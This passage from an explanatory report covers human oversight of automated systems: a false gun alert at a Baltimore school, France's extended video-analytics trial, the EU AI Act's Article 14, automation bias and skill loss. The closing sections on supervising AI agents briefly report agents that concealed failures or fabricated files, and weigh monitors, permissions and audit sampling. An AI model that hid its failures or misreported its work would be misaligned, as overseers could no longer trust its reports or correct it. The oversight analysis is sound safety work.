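People had already checked the alert and correctly cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

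| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's head of safety, its school safety manager and a county police official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

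The principal did not know that the alert had been cancelled. The school system had sent it to her only for her information, and its procedures required her to contact the central security staff. Maryland's inspector general for education found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the later message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police told her that they had cleared the school grounds.

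The weakness was that 15 people received the alert and could still act on it after receiving the cancellation. A more accurate detector would have prevented this particular alert, but the reviewers had corrected the error within two minutes. Adding reviewers, as EU law does for some biometric matches, would not have helped, because all three had reached the right answer. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. A cancelled alert could also display the word "cancelled" across the image, so that anyone looking at the picture would see it.

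Explanations of the software's mistake differ. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, and told The Baltimore Banner that it closely resembled a gun. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand rather than to the bag. According to CNN, Allen told a local television station that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". If the problem is how people hold things, more training pictures of snack bags won't help.

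The school system and the company said the software had worked as intended. It is meant to send doubtful pictures to people for a decision, so almost any false alert would fit that description. According to the inspector general, the software examines pictures from 9,500 cameras and had raised thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent of which required a call to the police. Even 10,000 alerts in two years would be only one per camera about every 700 days. That rate is much lower than any in the alert table above, but nearly all the alerts were still false because guns in schools are so rare.

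WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen's family and many others thought the alert was racially biased. The inspector general found no bias and said the software analyzes a moving object, not a person's race or gender. But software that does not use race can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people if their hands are harder to detect in poor light. Comparing false alert rates between groups would test this. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students, which testing the software could not show.

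### Extending the French law

The French trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. France's upper house, the Sénat, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to continue testing. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, writes that members of parliament and the evaluation committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

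Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no link with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to the end of 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), proposed during the debate on that law, would have ended the trial a year earlier, but it failed.

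In 2026 a wider security law, RIPOST, extended the trial again, to 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the green group in parliament, had tried to keep the 2027 end date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The Constitutional Council approved almost all of the law in August. Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister named airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's main station as possible sites. He called the software an additional tool for detecting abnormal situations and helping security forces respond.

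According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), police and transport operators could previously use the software only around particular events, usually for a few weeks. They can now use it near public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence for up to three months at a time, and the authorities can renew this indefinitely while the threat lasts. The group argues that a series of small steps is making surveillance permanent without a proper public debate, and that the authorities interpret "risk" so broadly that they have included Taylor Swift concerts.

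The supporters' best reply is that the software reports when someone has entered a forbidden area without identifying them, and a person decides what to do. The evaluation committee concluded that neither the system's design nor its use infringed public liberties. An automatic rule could also be fairer than human selection, since operators in British control rooms disproportionately followed young men and black people, often for no apparent reason.

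This reply is strongest for a locked railway tunnel, where almost nobody should be, and weaker for a public square. It also describes the current restrictions, which the software's users wanted to relax. RATP staff asked for software that could detect fights and follow individuals without biometrics, and one employee wanted it to find unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators suggested automatic searches for people in real time. La Quadrature du Net's concern about gradual expansion is realistic, even if the trial respected the law.

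Errors can also affect some people more than others even when the software uses no biometric data. In the French trial, the software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still as abandoned objects, and the Comité d'évaluation mentioned homeless people in particular. An operator can dismiss such an alert in seconds, but a homeless person who sits in the same station every day could repeatedly draw the operator's attention without having done anything.

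## Legal duties of human oversight and the supervision of AI agents

Under French law, a person decides what to do about an alert from video analytics. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight more generally, for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. This requirement would cover an AI agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that writes ordinary software.

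### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act puts the main duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026.

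The provider must also enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Pilots and drivers have had trouble with similar tasks.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Nine of 20 pilots looked at a wrong autopilot mode and did nothing about it |
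| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Someone who knows about the bias can still have it |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the airspeed, but 15 followed the false reading |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | A hurried reviewer may find it easier to agree |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The alert in Uber's test car came 0.2 seconds before impact |

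Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people using imperfect decision aids miss problems the aid doesn't flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and training or instructions have not prevented it. Telling overseers about automation bias is therefore a weak safeguard unless something in their work also makes them check the system's output.

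Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This could remove much of the protection, because police and border forces are obvious users of such systems. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people may belong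 to the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator.

Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of them. One reviewer would let ten through. Two reviewers whose mistakes were independent would let one through, but if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, they would let through five or six. A deployer can reduce the correlation by not telling the second reviewer what the first decided, but both will still be comparing the same pictures, and a blurred picture can mislead them both.

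Because the reviewers only have to respond to a match, this check does not require continuous watching, but it also does nothing about people the system fails to recognise.

### Whether the law requires continuous supervision

Article 14 does not require a deployer to have someone watch a system continuously. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants could have one person examine each ranking before anyone acts on it and another check for unfair patterns once a month, without either of them needing to watch the software run.

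The law is less clear for a system that acts within seconds. A stop button is useful only if a person or an alarm detects the problem in time. If the provider built no alarm, the deployer might have to rely on constant watching. The word "effectively" should then count against the design, since people have repeatedly failed at such watching even when they were trained and motivated. Courts have not settled this because the duties do not apply yet.

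The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Aircraft come under separate aviation law, for which EASA is drafting AI rules.

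### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials must be free to disagree with the machine, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from earlier experiments and field studies that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, because an official is supposedly there to catch the errors and can take the blame for them.

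Green proposed making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. It would then have to open that justification to public review and get the public's approval through a democratic process before using the algorithm.

Some evidence on officials is positive. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. Staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong than correct ones. They had other information about each family, which someone supervising an AI system may lack. This is a reason to test each arrangement, as Green wants, rather than assume that oversight always fails.

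Johann Laux accepted in 2024 that overseers are unreliable but, unlike Green, proposed checking the overseers themselves, using principles that democracies apply to officials. The two approaches are compatible. Green's would stop a bad system earlier, but it would also delay a good one, which matters if the officials the system would help are making many mistakes without it.

### Asking whether oversight is feasible

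In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to assess human oversight before relying on it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so assigning someone to the job does not in itself count as success. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the skill, the authority and a practical way to intervene at that moment.

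The framework separates three jobs. Someone may correct individual outputs in real time, engineers look for patterns over weeks, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules. Totals may make obvious an error that is invisible in any one case, such as a slight bias against a group of applicants.

Gaube and colleagues apply this to air traffic control, where AI can predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommend routes that avoid conflicts. A controller can accept a recommendation, change it or ignore it. Supervisors can merge or split areas of airspace to even out the workload. Engineers examine the logs, and many organisations have a basic backup system that does just enough to land every aircraft safely.

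Gaube and colleagues say that oversight is almost never infeasible in air traffic control, but they based this example on their own expertise, not on measurements. Air traffic control is also a favourable case, because controllers stay involved by constantly making decisions about the same traffic as the AI. An employee who receives an agent's finished work after an hour has had much less to keep them engaged. For systems of several interacting agents, Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that designers may need to set limits before the system starts.

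Filling in the framework can expose weaknesses even without measurements. In a hiring example, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. Two people checking a biometric match could do the same.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them

Bainbridge warned that people lose the skills automation leaves unused. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend her argument to AI agents. An agent asks for permission so often that its user gets tired and stops reading the requests. The agent also produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than anyone can examine them. With less practice at the underlying work, the user becomes worse at judging it.

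AI agents pose a danger that autopilots do not. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may favour those qualities over correctness. The agent would then become harder to check without anyone intending it.

The paper contains no new data, and most of the studies it cites concern people who use AI to help with a task, not people who oversee it. Someone who actively looks for errors and learns which ones they missed might well become better at oversight. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

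They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan with many steps, and that agents may change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The second point depends on how much those weaknesses change between versions.

### What people missed when checking a coding agent

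For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that they did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

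Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Inaction seldom caused the failures. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

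| How far participants got with silent defects | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants made two more fixes in other ways. The biggest drop was from checking something to checking something relevant, so software that suggests which requirements remain untested might help more than a reminder to be careful. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

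A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating.

Participants spent nearly twice as long on defects they recognised as on those they missed (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defects. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore penalise the best ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

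Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the six-task session and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. This is some evidence that people can oversee agents without becoming worse at it, at least when they get feedback. But participants may just have learned to expect traps, and such a short session cannot show what happens over months.

Participants in the experiment reviewed finished work rather than supervising continuously. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect. Serious errors by a good agent should be much rarer than that, which would make them easier to miss. On the other hand, some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

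### Keeping enough skill in reserve

The best evidence of skill loss over a longer period comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. After clinics introduced AI that points out such growths, the share of procedures in which doctors working without it found any fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the drop.

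Gan and Gan then use a mathematical model to study how much human skill an organisation should keep for when its automatic checker fails. In a simulation, they replace a weak checker with a much better one, and the share of errors detected rises from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works. But human skill then adds little from day to day, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the better checker first fails, the organisation's staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent if it had kept the weak checker.

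The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of errors, yet it still chooses less practice because the better checker saves more on ordinary days. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real workplace. The result also depends on skill becoming less valuable as the checker improves. If a better tool produced evidence that only an expert could interpret, employers would have a reason to keep more experts.

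Retraining people after a failure takes time. If staff keep a share *q* of their skill in each period and new training starts to help after *L* periods, an organisation that needs skill *K* throughout must start with

*K*/*q*^(*L* − 1).

With a 10 per cent loss per period and a delay of four periods, it must start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the skill it needs. It could also accept more false alarms during the failure. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no extra training.

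Some professions already require a minimum amount of practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to stay active, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return. Such rules need records of how much people practice. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly more by hand, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did. For reviewers of AI, Gan and Gan propose minimum practice without the checker and regular tests on known errors. Nobody has yet tested their proposal in a workplace.

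### How far the comparison with aircraft and cameras holds

Supervising AI agents is like watching a wall of security cameras because there is so much to check. If one person supervises 20 agents and each takes six actions a minute, the agents take two actions every second between them. Agents are also usually right, as autopilots are. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who examines every action will see thousands of good ones for each harmful one, which makes the harmful ones easy to miss, as rare targets were in the baggage experiments.

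| | Camera wall | Aircraft autopilot | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount to check | More than one person can watch | A few displays | Often more than one person can read |
| Evidence of reliability | Does not apply to an ordinary camera | Failure analysis before certification | Tests on selected tasks |
| Independent evidence | The pictures | Instruments and the view outside | Only what the designer provides |
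| Can it wait for a person? | No, events continue | No, the aircraft must keep flying | Usually, before it acts |

Aircraft makers must show that catastrophic failures are extremely rare. Developers cannot show this for an agent from the failure rates of its parts, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Aircraft software differs less from agents in this respect, because regulators accept it largely on the quality of its development process. Agents do have the advantage of acting often. If about 30,000 actions included no harmful ones, developers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. But somebody would have to check all 30,000, and the result might not apply to different work or a new version of the agent.

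Someone supervising an AI agent may have only the agent's summary of what it did, whereas a pilot can compare the autopilot's behaviour with an altimeter. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or fabricated files. Designers can partly fix this by testing the result directly and by having separate software record every action, so that a reviewer can compare the summary with the record.

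An agent can also usually wait, unlike an aircraft on final approach, so a designer can often stop the work until a person is ready to look at it. In this respect, supervising agents is easier than the evidence from aviation suggests.

### Substitutes for watching an agent

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to make better use of people's attention, but report no trials of them with agents. The argument for the simplest ones is based on how they work. For example, an agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete the records, whether or not anyone is watching. However, narrow permissions make the agent less useful, and a user tired of granting exceptions may remove the limits altogether.

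Designers can make many other actions reversible. An agent can edit a copy of a file, or hold an email for an hour before sending it. A missed error then takes time to fix but does no permanent damage, as long as somebody finds it before the email leaves or the backup expires. Payments and the publication of private data are much harder to undo, so they are better candidates for human approval.

Human approval works best when an agent rarely has to ask for it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day would ask about every 29 seconds if every action needed approval. If only the ten consequential actions needed it, the agent would ask about every 48 minutes, and the reviewer would have time to read each request. The rules for what counts as consequential should not depend on the agent's judgement, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge its importance.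 A series of small steps can also do serious harm even when no single step looks dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing a reviewer all the changes from one piece of work together, which would make such harm easier to spot.

An automatic monitor can check every action and pass suspicious ones to a person. It needs to fail for different reasons from the agent, and to raise few enough false alerts for someone to examine them properly. People can then audit a random sample of the actions it let through. If they examine a share *f* of all actions and recognise a bad one with probability *h*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad actions is

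1 − (1 − *fh*)^*k*.

If an audit samples 1 per cent of an agent's actions and reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the bad ones they see, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of catching a single bad action, but a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 500. Sampling is therefore good for discovering a recurring fault but very poor for stopping a single disaster, which permissions or approval have to prevent.

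Managers can measure the auditors' detection rate by planting known errors in the work being reviewed. As with test signals in the laboratory, the auditors should learn at once whether they were right. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the code goes into use.
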